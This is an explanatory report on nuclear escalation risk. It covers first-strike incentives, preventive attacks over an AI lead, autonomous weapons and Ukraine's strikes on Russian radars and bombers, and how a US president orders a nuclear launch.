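Missile defence can raise or lower the incentive to strike first, depending on what it protects. Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, found that a nationwide defence generally reduces stability if it is large enough to counter the other superpower's missiles. A country that strikes first has to stop only the missiles that survive its attack, so the defence sharply reduces the damage it would suffer from retaliation. They thought a small enough system might stop an accidental launch or an attack by a third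 country without reducing stability.

CSIS suggests short-range interceptors that could protect only American missile silos, along with better protection for bombers at their bases. These measures would help American weapons survive an attack but would not stop Chinese retaliation against American cities, so China would have less reason to fear them than a nationwide missile defense.

### How often leaders strike first

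Preemptive wars are rare. According to a Carnegie Council essay, the political scientist Dan Reiter counts only three in the past century: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea, and the Six-Day War of 1967. Leaders have feared an attack in many crises and have nearly always waited.

The 1967 war is the closest match to the model. Israel destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground in the first hours, so it lost far less by striking first than it would have if Egypt had struck first. Nuclear powers have rarely been able to expect a similar result. Preemption may therefore be rare because leaders are cautious, or only because they have seldom had the chance to disarm an enemy. If the second explanation is right, better sensors could make preemption more common.

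No nuclear power has attacked another with nuclear weapons in the 77 years since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. That period includes the 1950s, when Wohlstetter thought American bombers were dangerously exposed. But at 95 percent confidence, this record is still compatible with an annual risk of up to about 4 percent. At that rate, an attack within the next 20 years would be slightly more likely than not.

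Another objection is that even a few surviving warheads deter. Suppose retaliation after a successful first strike would kill 10 million of the attacker's people, while being struck first would kill 100 million. A leader who counted only the dead would strike first if the chance of being attacked seemed higher than 10 percent. Another leader might think that losing 10 million people would destroy the country almost as completely as losing 100 million, and rate the harm at 90 and 100. That leader's threshold would be 90 percent.

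The objection is strong if most leaders think like the second one, and the long nuclear peace suggests that many have. CSIS says the fewer than 30 Chinese warheads in its calculation would be "devastating" to American cities. But supporters of the planned American missile shield hope it will stop an attack of about that size. When they say so, Beijing has reason to wonder which kind of leader it faces, and it may fear an attack even if its few warheads are enough to deter one.

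The model also makes preemption look easier to justify than it is because it treats *q* as fixed. A government that puts the chance of attack at 30 percent can try to lower that chance by telephoning the other side, pulling back some forces or offering a concession. Preemption makes sense only if it is better than all of these. That condition is hard to meet in most crises, but easier when leaders think they have minutes instead of days. Ellsberg also warned that a government might attack through impulse, poor coordination or a subordinate's unauthorised action, which no threshold would prevent.

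### Attacking before a rival gains a decisive lead in AI

A country might also attack because it expects a rival's lead in AI to make its own deterrent useless in a few years. This would be a preventive attack, and it could happen even if *q*, the chance that the rival is about to strike, were zero.

Leaders then have to compare the loss from attacking now with the expected loss from being weaker later. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the rival gains a decisive lead, and a 40 percent chance that it would use such a lead to disarm or subjugate the other country, a loss of 100. The expected loss from waiting is 0.5 × 0.4 × 100, or 20. If attacking now would mean a loss of 60, waiting is much better. Attacking becomes better if the two chances multiply to more than 60 percent, as they would at 80 percent each, or if leaders find a way to attack that reduces their loss to less than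 20.

The leading country could promise not to exploit its advantage, but it could not bind its future governments to that promise. A rival's growth is therefore frightening even when its present leaders are peaceful. The Carnegie Council essay calls preventive wars common, at least if one accepts the attackers' reasons for starting them.

Nuclear weapons make preventive attacks much less attractive. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, but it did not try to keep its monopoly by attacking the Soviet Union. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and Iranian nuclear sites in 2025, but neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons to retaliate with. 38 North expects North Korea to conclude from Iran's experience that finished weapons protect a country but the mere option to build them does not.

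A country falling behind in AI would also have time to respond in other ways, such as adding decoys or copying the leading country's models, since even Pimpale expects the leading country to need two to five years to build the hardware for a disarming strike.

A nuclear attack would also be a poor way to stop an AI programme. The leader could keep copies of its models in many places and rebuild its data centres, and its surviving submarines could destroy the attacker. Sabotage, a cyberattack or a conventional strike on power stations and computing centres would bring the attacker smaller losses and be easier to deny. If the attacker lost 10 instead of 60, such an attack would look better than waiting in the example above.

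A country whose computing centres were sabotaged might not see the attack as limited. If the centres also supported its armed forces, it could take the sabotage for the start of a larger war. Even before any sabotage, a leading country would have a reason to preempt if it expected its rival to act before the gap between them grew too wide.

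## Could autonomous weapons turn a conventional war nuclear?

A conventional war could turn nuclear even if neither side set out to attack the other's deterrent. SIPRI's *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025) separates deliberate escalation, which a government intends, from accidental escalation, which follows from a mistake or an unauthorised act. In inadvertent escalation, a government acts on purpose but doesn't expect the result, usually because it didn't realise how much the line it crossed mattered to its rival. It might bomb a radar to protect its own aircraft without considering that the enemy also uses that radar to detect nuclear missiles.

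### Equipment that serves both kinds of war

Nuclear and conventional forces are entangled when they share bases, sensors or communications. American early-warning satellites detect both nuclear and conventional missiles, and Russia's Iskander launchers fire short-range missiles that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads. In *Escalation Through Entanglement* (2018), James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment warned that conventional weapons can increasingly threaten shared command systems in space or far from the fighting.

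In *For Better or for Worse*, Acton (2019) uses the term "incidental attack" for a strike that damages nuclear command as a side effect. The attacker hits equipment shared by nuclear and conventional forces, intending only to weaken the enemy's conventional operations. He thinks such attacks are becoming more likely because China, Russia and the United States all plan to hit enemy command systems in a conventional war. They are also becoming more harmful, since American nuclear command relies more on shared equipment than it used to and has fewer backups after decades of cost-cutting.

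A new conventional weapon can also make an enemy's nuclear early-warning sensors useful in a conventional war. Ground radars mostly miss long-range hypersonic gliders, so satellites are the best way to detect a launch. If the United States used conventionally armed gliders against Russia, US commanders would have a reason to blind Russian early-warning satellites, which previously played little part in conventional war.

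### How one strike could lead to a nuclear alert

In RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), Burgess Laird imagines a war in the Baltic around 2030. After Russia invades, NATO sends swarms of autonomous weapons against air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad, a Russian region between Poland and Lithuania. One target could be a radar that guides Russian air-defence missiles and also sends data to the nuclear warning system.

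The drones destroy the radar, and NATO aircraft can fly more safely. Russian officers lose part of their radar coverage to the west, perhaps just as they lose contact with a command post. They know what NATO hit but not why, and an attacker preparing a disarming strike would want to destroy the same radar first. Moscow can wait, put its nuclear forces on higher alert, or use some nuclear weapons while its command system still works. If it raises the alert level, NATO detects mobile launchers leaving their garrisons and has to judge whether Russia is about to attack.

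Acton names two pressures in this situation besides the fear of losing one's weapons. One is "misinterpreted warning", in which the victim takes the strike as a sign that the enemy is about to use nuclear weapons. The other is the "damage-limitation window". A country that hopes to shoot down or destroy many enemy missiles if the war turns nuclear needs its sensors to do so, and it may escalate before it loses them.

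A strike is more alarming when a conventional motive explains it less well. In an invented example, Russian leaders initially see a 5 percent chance that NATO is preparing a disarming strike, and believe that, if so, NATO would be 90 percent likely to destroy the radar. If they think NATO would be 30 percent likely to destroy it in a purely conventional war, the strike raises their estimate to about 14 percent. If they put that likelihood at 2 percent, their estimate rises to about 70 percent. If they put it at 90 percent, their estimate stays at 5 percent, because they consider the strike equally likely in either case.

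This supports Acton's simplest remedy, teaching officers and officials on both sides that an attack on shared equipment may have a conventional purpose. But the remedy addresses only the misreading. Even if Moscow judged NATO's motive correctly, it would still have lost the radar and would get less warning of a later attack.

Ordinary missiles could destroy the same radar. Autonomous weapons can attack in greater numbers and keep attacking when the enemy jams their links to human operators. Laird expects Russia to see American swarms as one more conventional threat to its nuclear forces.

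### Ukraine's strikes on Russian warning radars

Ukraine attacked two Russian early-warning radar sites with drones in May 2024, according to *Ukraine Strikes Russian Early-Warning Radars* (Liang, 2024). The drones struck Armavir, east of Crimea, on 22 May and Orsk, some 1,500 kilometres from Ukrainian-held territory, a few days later. Satellite images showed damage to at least one of the two radars at Armavir but none to the one at Orsk.

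Ukrainian officials said the radars at Armavir and Orsk monitored their forces, drones and missiles. In *The United States Should Not Further Loosen Its Prohibition*, a commentary on Ukraine's use of American weapons, Acton (2024) found this only partly plausible. The Armavir radar could probably detect Ukrainian ballistic missiles over a small area that included Crimea, but the Orsk radar was too far away to matter.

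The Orsk attack had no conventional motive, which should have made it the more alarming one. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so the attack could have been preparation for a nuclear strike only if Washington was behind it. Dmitry Rogozin, a former Russian deputy prime minister, suggested publicly that the United States might have known about the strikes or directed them. American officials told Ukraine they were concerned, and Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, warned of an "asymmetrical response".

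Acton thought the strikes had probably done little harm to the warning system as a whole, because parts of it overlap. He worried more that Russia would expect further attacks and put its nuclear forces on higher alert to discourage them. Russian doctrine already allowed nuclear use in response to conventional attacks on nuclear command. Acton thought such a response was unlikely in this case, but pointed out that the first Trump administration had made a similar threat about American warning systems.

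### The attack on Russia's bombers

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked part of Russia's nuclear force. Trucks carried small drones, hidden in wooden cabins, to within a few kilometres of several Russian air bases. The cabin roofs were opened by remote control and the drones flew out. Ukraine said it had used 117 drones and hit 41 aircraft. According to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks*, all the confirmed losses were at two bases, Belaya in Siberia and Olenya in the far north.

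Independent counts were much lower than Ukraine's. American officials thought the drones had destroyed around 10 aircraft. OSW, a Polish research institute, used footage and satellite images to confirm that the drones had destroyed or damaged eight Tu-95s and four Tu-22M3s. Those 12 aircraft made up nearly 10 percent of the bomber force's striking power. CEPA cites open-source estimates of at least 22 aircraft destroyed or damaged. CSIS reports a view that Ukraine might have knocked out up to 70 percent of Russia's working strategic bombers. Twelve bombers would be 70 percent only if Russia had about 17 in working order, so the 70 percent figure probably relies on Ukraine's own claim.

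Ukraine had a clear conventional reason to attack these bombers, since Russia uses them to launch cruise missiles at Ukraine. The Insider notes that two of the missiles the bombers carry, the Kh-101 and the Kh-22, also come in nuclear versions. Russia has also fired Kh-55 missiles at Ukraine after removing their nuclear warheads, according to British intelligence reports cited by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026).

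#### How autonomous the drones were

Sources disagree about how autonomous the drones in Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web were. OSW describes AI-based guidance, and Ukraine's security service said AI helped the drones navigate and find bombers. Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) describes them as remotely operated, while the trade magazine Inside Unmanned Systems calls the extent of autonomy unclear.

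The most detailed evidence comes from *Walking Into Spiderwebs* (Weaver, 2025). Nicholas Weaver, a computer security researcher who also develops drones, concluded from the released footage that an open-source autopilot flew the drones to preset points and people then steered them to the aircraft. The drones approached at about 10 metres a second, although that type can fly at 40, and one landed on a bomber's wing. This is how a person would fly a drone over a slow network connection. A fully autonomous attack could have launched 20 drones at once, leaving the defenders no time to react.

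If Weaver is right, people chose the targets, so the drones were not autonomous weapons in the strict sense. But he thinks similar hardware, costing about $200 per drone, could support a fully autonomous attack. Such drones would not need a data link, so Russia could not stop them by shutting down mobile networks.

#### How Russia responded

The Russian defence ministry acknowledged the attack but disputed how much damage it had done, according to Horowitz. Russia moved its surviving bombers to the major bases farthest from Ukraine. Trench Art's *Ukraine's Smuggled Drone Raid May Have Knocked Out an 8th Tu-95 Bomber* reported that 40 Tu-95s were parked there in the open by mid-July. Russia did not use nuclear weapons, but on 6 June it bombarded Ukrainian cities with conventional missiles and drones, which the ministry called a response to "terrorist acts".

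### What Russia's restraint shows

An analysis published by the Carnegie Endowment (2025) concludes that such attacks will not provoke a nuclear response in a local conventional war, because Russia's nuclear doctrine is aimed at the United States. The two cases show that Russia doesn't treat every attack on its nuclear equipment as the start of a nuclear war.

But neither attack came close to disarming Russia. Bombers carry only about a ninth of its deployed warheads, so losing a tenth of the bombers affects about 1 percent of the total. Ukraine also had no nuclear weapons to follow up with. In Laird's Baltic war, the side destroying the radars would have American nuclear weapons behind it, so Russian leaders would have much better reason to fear a disarming strike.

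There have also been too few such attacks to rule out a serious risk. If each of three attacks carried a 10 percent chance of nuclear use, there would still be a 73 percent chance that none of them led to it. Acton warned after the radar strikes that an uneventful outcome should not hide the danger.

Russia responded by revising its nuclear doctrine in November 2024, six months after the radar strikes. The revision put more emphasis on air attacks as grounds for nuclear use. The new text explicitly includes uncrewed aircraft, which SIPRI attributes to concern over Ukrainian drones. The revision did not deter Ukraine from attacking the bombers.

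### Fighting at machine speed

Military planners want autonomous weapons partly because the weapons can act before an enemy can respond. Laird argues that such speed is much riskier against a nuclear power than against a country like Iraq or Serbia. A government that fears losing its army within hours may feel it has to strike first, or threaten nuclear use before it understands what is happening. The fighting may also move too fast for leaders to exchange messages or consider a settlement.

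Opposing autonomous systems could also escalate a conflict by reacting to each other. Each side can test its software only against its best guess of how the enemy's software will behave. A similar problem contributed to the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading helped send American share prices sharply down and back up within about half an hour. Stock exchanges can suspend trading when that happens, but there is no equivalent authority to stop the fighting between two countries.

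If each attack provokes an average of 1.5 attacks in reply, a single attack leads to about 58 attacks in the tenth round. If officers take an hour to approve each round, reaching that point takes ten hours, which leaves time to telephone the other side. If machines take a minute, it takes ten minutes. But if each attack provokes only half an attack on average, the fighting dies out at either speed. The rules for responding therefore matter more than speed alone, though faster responses leave less time to correct a bad rule.

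Autonomous weapons may also fail to recognize restraint. A commander might reduce attacks to give diplomats a chance, but an enemy system designed to exploit every opening could respond by advancing. Programmers could program it to hold back during a lull, but they would have to anticipate what a lull would mean before the war began.

Agreed rules for encounters between uncrewed ships and aircraft might reduce accidents and escalation driven by algorithms. Expert players in a tabletop game run by two American research organisations, the Center for a New American Security and the Hoover Institution, saw such rules as the best way to do this. They concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt them even if China refused or cheated (Breaking Defense, 2024).

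### Attacks that nobody ordered

Autonomous weapons make it harder to tell an accident from a deliberate attack. Suppose NATO sends 200 drones to destroy Russian air-defence radars, with instructions to leave early-warning radars alone. If each drone has an independent 1 percent chance of attacking an early-warning radar by mistake, there is an 87 percent chance that at least one will. NATO could truthfully call it an error, but a government that had ordered the attack would say the same, and Russia could not inspect the software to find out.

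Autonomy could also prevent some of these mistakes. Large early-warning radars don't move, so programmers can put their coordinates on a list of prohibited targets. A pilot might forget the list under stress, which doesn't affect software. But the list works only if the drones can determine their own position, which is harder when the enemy jams satellite navigation.

### A third party that provokes two others

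The victim may also blame the wrong country. Johnson (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, revives the Cold War term "catalytic" for a nuclear war that a third party provokes between two nuclear powers. At the time, the main fear was that a small nuclear state would deliberately provoke a war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Johnson argues that AI makes provocation easier, for example by helping a group without nuclear weapons hack a warning system or spread convincing false reports during a crisis.

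His main example, which did not involve AI, was a website's false report in 2016 that Israel had threatened Pakistan with a nuclear attack. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, responded by reminding Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear power too. The Israeli defence ministry said the report was false, and the dispute did not escalate further.

Autonomous drones would offer a physical way to do the same thing. Weaver points out that a saboteur could hide a small drone near its target, switched off, and leave the country days before the attack. If the drone could find the target by itself, there would be no radio link to trace. An attack on a warning radar during a US-Russian crisis could then look like an American one.

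No third party has ever provoked a nuclear war between two other countries, known as a catalytic war, and doing so would be difficult. It would have to act when two nuclear powers already half expected to fight, and both would have strong reasons to check who was responsible. It is more likely that a country fighting its own war would raise tension between two others as a side effect, as Ukraine did when it hit Russian early-warning radars.

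### RAND's wargame

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) reports on a RAND wargame that tested some of these ideas. Its lead author, Yuna Huh Wong, describes the scenario in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). China dominates East Asia, the United States, Japan and South Korea try to balance its power, and all of them have autonomous weapons. The players could choose how much autonomy to give their systems, and some used that choice to signal resolve.

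The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research organisation, describes the wargame move by move. During a joint exercise, Japan and the United States made their ships' missile defences fully autonomous, but China only watched. China then followed its AI system's instructions and sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American players could not understand the purpose of the blockade, and it failed. China then turned to submarine warfare, sank an uncrewed cargo ship and shot down uncrewed aircraft that were hunting its submarines.

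Japan and the United States responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, which caused the first deaths. "It was a different game after that," Wong said. China fired missiles at the Japanese and American fleets, which withdrew after suffering casualties. China then declared victory. Nobody used nuclear weapons, but the American side said it would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers if the game had continued.

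RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. But other causes are at least as prominent in the move-by-move account, since the American players misunderstood the blockade and the worst escalation followed the deaths of the submarine's crew. RAND also judged escalation least likely when people make the decisions and machines do the fighting, and most likely when machines make the decisions and people are in the line of fire. But China mostly had the riskier arrangement and its opponents the safer one, so the game could not separate the effect of the technology from the aims and personalities of the players. To do that, the researchers would have had to replay it with the arrangements reversed.

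According to *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026), most wargames have few runs and many uncontrolled variables, and players feel more pressure to act than real leaders do. The RAND players also had to rely on assumptions about future machines, because neither China nor the United States had deployed such forces on a large scale by 2020. The game can show how a crisis might escalate, but not how likely escalation is.

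### Losses without deaths

Autonomous weapons could also make escalation less likely, because a government that loses only a machine has no deaths to avenge. After Iran shot down an uncrewed American surveillance aircraft in June 2019, Trump called off a retaliatory strike. He said it would have killed about 150 people, which he considered disproportionate. If Iran had killed a pilot, he would have found it harder to hold back.

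However, the RAND game suggests that an attacker may go further against uncrewed forces than against crewed ones, because destroying them kills no one. In the game, China may have considered it safe to attack uncrewed ships and aircraft, and it continued until its opponents responded by killing a submarine crew.

The argument also applies only when the machine itself is destroyed. If a drone wrecks an early-warning radar, the victim loses part of its ability to detect a nuclear attack, even if nobody dies.

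Horowitz's broader reason for doubt is that leaders want to control escalation themselves, so they avoid arrangements that would limit their choices. Nuclear powers have also long planned for sudden conventional defeat, and even a very fast defeat would not necessarily lead to nuclear use. He accepts that command systems shared by conventional and nuclear forces complicate this argument, since a purely conventional war could put nuclear forces at risk.

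A leader can keep full control of nuclear weapons and still inherit a conventional war plan that includes incidental attacks. Acton's example from 2019 is the defence of the Baltic states, where NATO had few troops and relied on rapid reinforcement. To gain time for reinforcements to arrive, the United States would probably have had to strike command systems deep inside Russia. Stationing more troops in the Baltic states in peacetime would have reduced that need, but Russia would have seen them as a provocation. Acton suggests making one senior Pentagon official responsible for finding such risks early enough for planners to change the plans.

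## How does a US president order a nuclear launch?

The US president alone decides whether to use nuclear weapons, a power analysts call sole authority. No statute explicitly grants it. Presidents established it after 1945, at first to stop the armed forces from using the bomb without their approval.

### Where the power comes from

General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, wrote the order to bomb Hiroshima, and the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, approved it. President Harry Truman did not sign it. Groves later described Truman's part as "one of noninterference".

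*All the King's Weapons*, Knight-Boyle's study of launch authority for the Federation of American Scientists, traces the president's control to 10 August 1945, the day after the Nagasaki bombing. Groves reported that a third bomb would be ready in about a week. George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, replied that nobody was to release it over Japan "without express authority from the President". Truman told his cabinet that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible.

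A year later, Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which put the weapons in the hands of a civilian commission. The president could tell the commission to hand weapons over to the military for whatever purpose "he deems necessary in the interest of national defense". *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, an entry on the history website The President and the Bomb, explains that this clause covers who holds the weapons, not who may order their use. Even so, people often cite it as the legal basis for sole authority. Truman never let the armed forces hold more than nine complete weapons. By January 1961, the military held about 90 percent of a stockpile of more than 18,000, but still needed the president's permission to use them.

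In May 1948, the secretary of the army, Kenneth Royall, was still asking who could authorise an atomic attack. He thought the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, might do so on their own initiative. The State Department replied that the question had never officially come before it, according to *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman* (The President and the Bomb). That July, Truman told his defence secretary that he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to use the bomb.

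NSC-30, a National Security Council paper from September 1948, left the decision to use atomic weapons to the president "when he considers such decision to be required". It also advised against deciding in advance whether or when to use them.

In 1950 the White House claimed that "by law" only the president could authorise an atomic attack, although there was no such statute. The usual argument now, which came later, is that the president has this authority as commander in chief. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, calls the authority "inherent" in that role.

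| Basis | What it settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Statute: the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 | The president controls the delivery of weapons to the armed forces | Who may order their use |
| Policy: NSC-30 and later presidential guidance, reaffirmed in 2013 and 2024 | Within the executive branch, only the president decides | Whether a particular strike is lawful |
| Constitution: the president's role as commander in chief and Congress's power to declare war | The president may respond to a nuclear attack | Whether first use needs Congress's approval |

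Lawyers disagree most about first use. DiPippa (2019), in *Nuclear Weapons, the War Powers, and the Constitution*, sets out the conventional view that a president may defend the country without Congress's approval but needs it for an offensive war, and adds that practice was never that simple. NTI's *The President and Nuclear Weapons*, a legal study from a US group that works to reduce nuclear risks, finds a strong argument that the president must ask Congress before striking a nuclear threat that is not yet imminent. This might differ if the United States were already fighting a conventional war or had suffered a conventional attack.

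### When commanders had permission in advance

Truman's successor, Dwight Eisenhower, delegated some of this control. Warning systems and communications were poor in the 1950s, so Soviet bombers might have arrived before anyone could reach the president. In April 1956 Eisenhower gave air-defence forces advance permission to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking the United States. In 1959 he approved instructions that let certain senior commanders respond to a major attack if they could not reach him in time.

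This pre-delegation was formally consistent with sole authority, because the commanders would be acting on the president's permission, but in practice someone else could have started a nuclear war. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, warned John F. Kennedy that a commander who faced a substantial Russian military action and could not reach the president "could start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative".

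From 1957 to 1968, standing orders code-named Furtherance called for a "full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States. Lyndon Johnson revised the orders after every adviser at an October 1968 meeting urged him to. The new orders required commanders to answer a conventional attack with conventional forces only.

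Later presidents withdrew the remaining permissions as warning and communications improved. The last one Knight-Boyle found, which ended in 1992, let the head of North American air defence use low-yield weapons under strict conditions. Submarine crews who had lost contact with Washington could still physically launch until 1997, when the Pentagon finished installing a coded lock on their missiles. Robert Kehler, a retired general who led US Strategic Command from 2011 to 2013, told Knight-Boyle that officials had gradually concluded that "the risks outweighed the benefits".

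The United States now prepares for the loss of its president in other ways. Launch authority passes to the vice president or the next successor, and command aircraft can take over if an attack destroys the command centres on the ground.

### From warning to launch

Most of the planning happens long before a crisis. The president sets broad objectives in secret guidance, and the Pentagon turns them into targets and attack plans, which lawyers check against the law of war. Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, keeps the plans up to date, for example by removing silos that Russia has dismantled. The finished options go into a "black book" that stays near the president. A former aide to Bill Clinton compared the simplified version of the book to a "Denny's breakfast menu". The president can also ask for a new option. Planners could design a small strike fairly quickly, but in a crisis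 they would not have time to design one with hundreds of weapons.

Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, distinguishes cases where the military wakes up the president from cases where the president wakes up the military. The procedure was designed for the first kind. Satellites detect the heat of missiles taking off and alert command centres in Colorado, Nebraska and the Pentagon, where officers judge whether the attack is real. In a massive surprise attack they would probably call the president at once, while in a less urgent case they would consult senior officials first. Ground radars can confirm the attack about ten minutes after launch, depending on where the missiles came from. The radars and satellites rely on different physical principles, so a single fault is less likely to affect both.

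The president then joins an emergency conference with the secretary of defence, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, the head of Strategic Command and others, though some of them might be out of reach in a real attack. The officials brief the president on the attack and the options, which include waiting. A military aide who is always nearby carries the "football", a briefcase of about 40 pounds that holds the black book and communications equipment.

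To order a launch, the president reads out a code from a card called the "biscuit". The code proves that the speaker is the president, but it doesn't unlock any weapons. The Pentagon's command centre then broadcasts an encrypted message of about 150 characters to the crews. The message contains the chosen plan, the launch time and the codes that unlock the missiles.

Launch crews check the message against codes in their own safes. Five crews of two officers each control a squadron of 50 silo missiles, and the missiles launch if any two crews turn their keys. The launch would go ahead even if all six officers in three crews refused. Four officers could stop it by refusing, but only if each was in a different crew. Nobody can recall or disarm the missiles after launch.

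| Stage | Response to incoming missiles | Strike the president initiates |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Satellites detect the launch almost instantly | The president contacts a command centre |
| Conference | Within minutes of the enemy launch | As long as it takes |
| Radar confirmation | About 10 minutes after the enemy launch | None needed |
| President's decision | Less than 10 minutes | No deadline |
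| Sending the order | About 1 minute | About 1 minute |
| Silo missiles fire | As little as 2 minutes after the order arrives | The same |
| Submarine missiles ready to fire | About 15 minutes after the order arrives | The same |
| First enemy warheads land | About 30 minutes after launch from Russia, or 15 from a submarine near the coast | None on the way |

The ten-minute estimate makes most sense for an attack that begins with missiles from a nearby submarine. If those missiles take 15 minutes to arrive and the president joins the conference after four, eight minutes are left for the briefing and the decision, allowing three minutes to send the order and fire the silo missiles. If all the missiles came from Russia, a president who waited ten minutes for radar confirmation would still have about 17 minutes.

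Even in a surprise attack, the deadline applies mainly to silo missiles, which carry less than a quarter of the deployed American warheads. Submarines already at sea would survive, so the president could retaliate hours later if the order could still reach them. Greg Weaver, a former nuclear planner on the Pentagon's Joint Staff, told Knight-Boyle that losing the silo missiles would matter less in a crisis, because more submarines would be at sea and bombers would be on alert.

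When the president initiates the strike, there are no incoming missiles to limit the time for a decision. Kehler said the command centre would probably take time to ask questions and bring in senior officials. As head of Strategic Command, he would first have asked his own staff why the president was calling about nuclear weapons. A president who expected an enemy attack might still feel hurried, but that pressure would come from the president's own judgement of the enemy, which could be wrong.

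### Who has to agree

The president has no legal duty to consult anyone before ordering a nuclear launch, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order. Under the procedure Truman approved in 1952, orders passed through the secretary of defence, who had no veto.

General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, caused some confusion about the launch process in 2021. On 8 January, two days after rioters stormed the US Capitol, House speaker Nancy Pelosi phoned to ask him about Donald Trump's ability to launch nuclear weapons. Milley (2021) gave his account of the call in a memorandum to Congress that September, *General Milley's 8 January phone call with Speaker Pelosi*. He recalled telling her that the president is the sole launch authority but "doesn't launch them alone". He described himself as part of the "chain of communication" but not the chain of command. He also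 wrote that a decision conference is "required" to authenticate the order, and that its purpose includes discussing whether the order is legal and proportionate.

Some readers took this to mean that a launch needs the chairman's involvement, or even approval. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), a US research group, rejected that reading because the chairman only advises. Milley's memorandum supports the institute's view, since it says orders to commanders go through the chairman "unless otherwise directed".

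In *A Sobering Duty*, a CSIS history of how presidents have handled launch authority, Kos and Gibbons (2025) see consultation as a requirement in practice, because a conference with advisers has to come before the order. The advisers can object, but the president can ignore them.

### Why refusal is an uncertain check

Officers must obey lawful orders and refuse unlawful ones. Kehler (2017), in *Statement of General C. Robert Kehler*, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that this applies to nuclear orders too. Under the law of war, an attack must serve a military purpose and distinguish military targets from civilians. The expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the military gain. Kehler said he and other senior leaders had shared responsibility for settling any legal doubts before an order reached the crews.

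But an officer's objection may only lead the president to change the order, not abandon it. In 2017 General John Hyten, then head of Strategic Command, said senior officers would respond to an illegal order by offering the president legal ways to achieve the same aim. The Congressional Research Service also thinks legal doubts are more likely to lead to consultation and a revised order than to refusal.

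Few people would know enough to refuse a launch order. A missile crew underground cannot tell whether the United States is under attack, and Feaver told senators that officers presume an order from a competent authority is legal. According to The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, they may presume this unless the order is obviously illegal or they know it to be unlawful. Those who might know enough to refuse are mainly the senior officers at the command centre and the head of Strategic Command. They would have to decide quickly, and most are not lawyers. If they refused a lawful order, they could face up to five years in prison in peacetime, or death in wartime.

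War also makes it easier to argue that a strike is legal. Greg Weaver gives the example of an attack that would kill seven million Russian civilians but save 170 million Americans. He considers that proportionate, although planners would have to convince a lawyer that the strike would save those lives. Whether it would depends on what Russia would otherwise do, which nobody could prove during a war.

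Jack Goldsmith, a law professor who once headed the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, doubts that the law would restrain Trump at all. In Executive Functions' *Trump, Iran, Nuclear Weapons*, an essay from the 2026 war with Iran, he estimates that most international lawyers would consider most or all nuclear strikes in that war illegal. But he expects government lawyers to approve whatever the president wants. They had recently approved attacks on suspected drug boats, and had apparently accepted without question the White House's claim that the United States was in an armed conflict with the cartels. An officer who asked for a legal opinion might therefore get one that supported the order.

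Goldsmith also finds little protection in the official policy of considering nuclear use only in "extreme circumstances" to defend vital interests. The policy is not legally binding, and Trump had already told Congress that the conventional strikes on Iran advanced vital national interests. When the New York Times asked Trump in January 2026 whether anything limited his global powers, he named his own morality and mind.

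The United States did not use nuclear weapons against Iran, but this doesn't show whether Goldsmith was right, because outsiders can't tell whether the president never gave the order or his officers talked him out of it.

An officer could also disobey without a legal excuse, at the risk of dismissal or a court martial. In 1974 the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, reportedly told commanders to check with him or with Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, before carrying out a launch order from Richard Nixon. Historians still dispute what he said. Knight-Boyle points out that the commanders would have had no duty to follow such an instruction.

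Former officials are more confident that the system would stop a president who wanted to attack for no reason. Greg Weaver told Knight-Boyle that a president "can't just start a nuclear war", and Kehler could not imagine senior officers simply going along with an illegal order. CNAS's *The President (Probably) Isn't Going To Nuke Anything This Week* (2021) also argues that presidents can't use nuclear weapons however they wish. But Weaver also said there isn't much protection against a president who behaves erratically during a war. Goldsmith was writing about a war that had already begun, so he and Weaver disagree less than they seem to.

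### Why one person decides

Truman wanted an elected civilian to control the bomb because he feared that generals would use it too readily. Bob Corker, who chaired the Senate committee's 2017 hearing, said that no general, admiral or defence secretary can order nuclear use because it must be under political control. Critics now worry more about the president, and some of the reassurances they are given depend on generals refusing orders. Senator Ed Markey objected at the hearing that nobody should have to trust the generals to be a check on the president.

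During the Cold War, speed became the main argument for letting the president alone order a launch, because a Soviet missile attack would have left no time to assemble Congress or the cabinet. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, said the system was "designed for speed and decisiveness", not for debating the decision.

Supporters also argue that a single decision-maker makes deterrence more credible. If a launch needed several people's consent, an enemy might hope to kill one of them or expect them to disagree. Participants in a discussion reported by CSIS worried that limits on the president could delay a response to an imminent attack and make American threats less believable to enemies and allies. But Feaver testified at the Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing *Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2019) that measures to ensure the weapons always work when needed can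 make it harder to prevent their accidental or unauthorized use.

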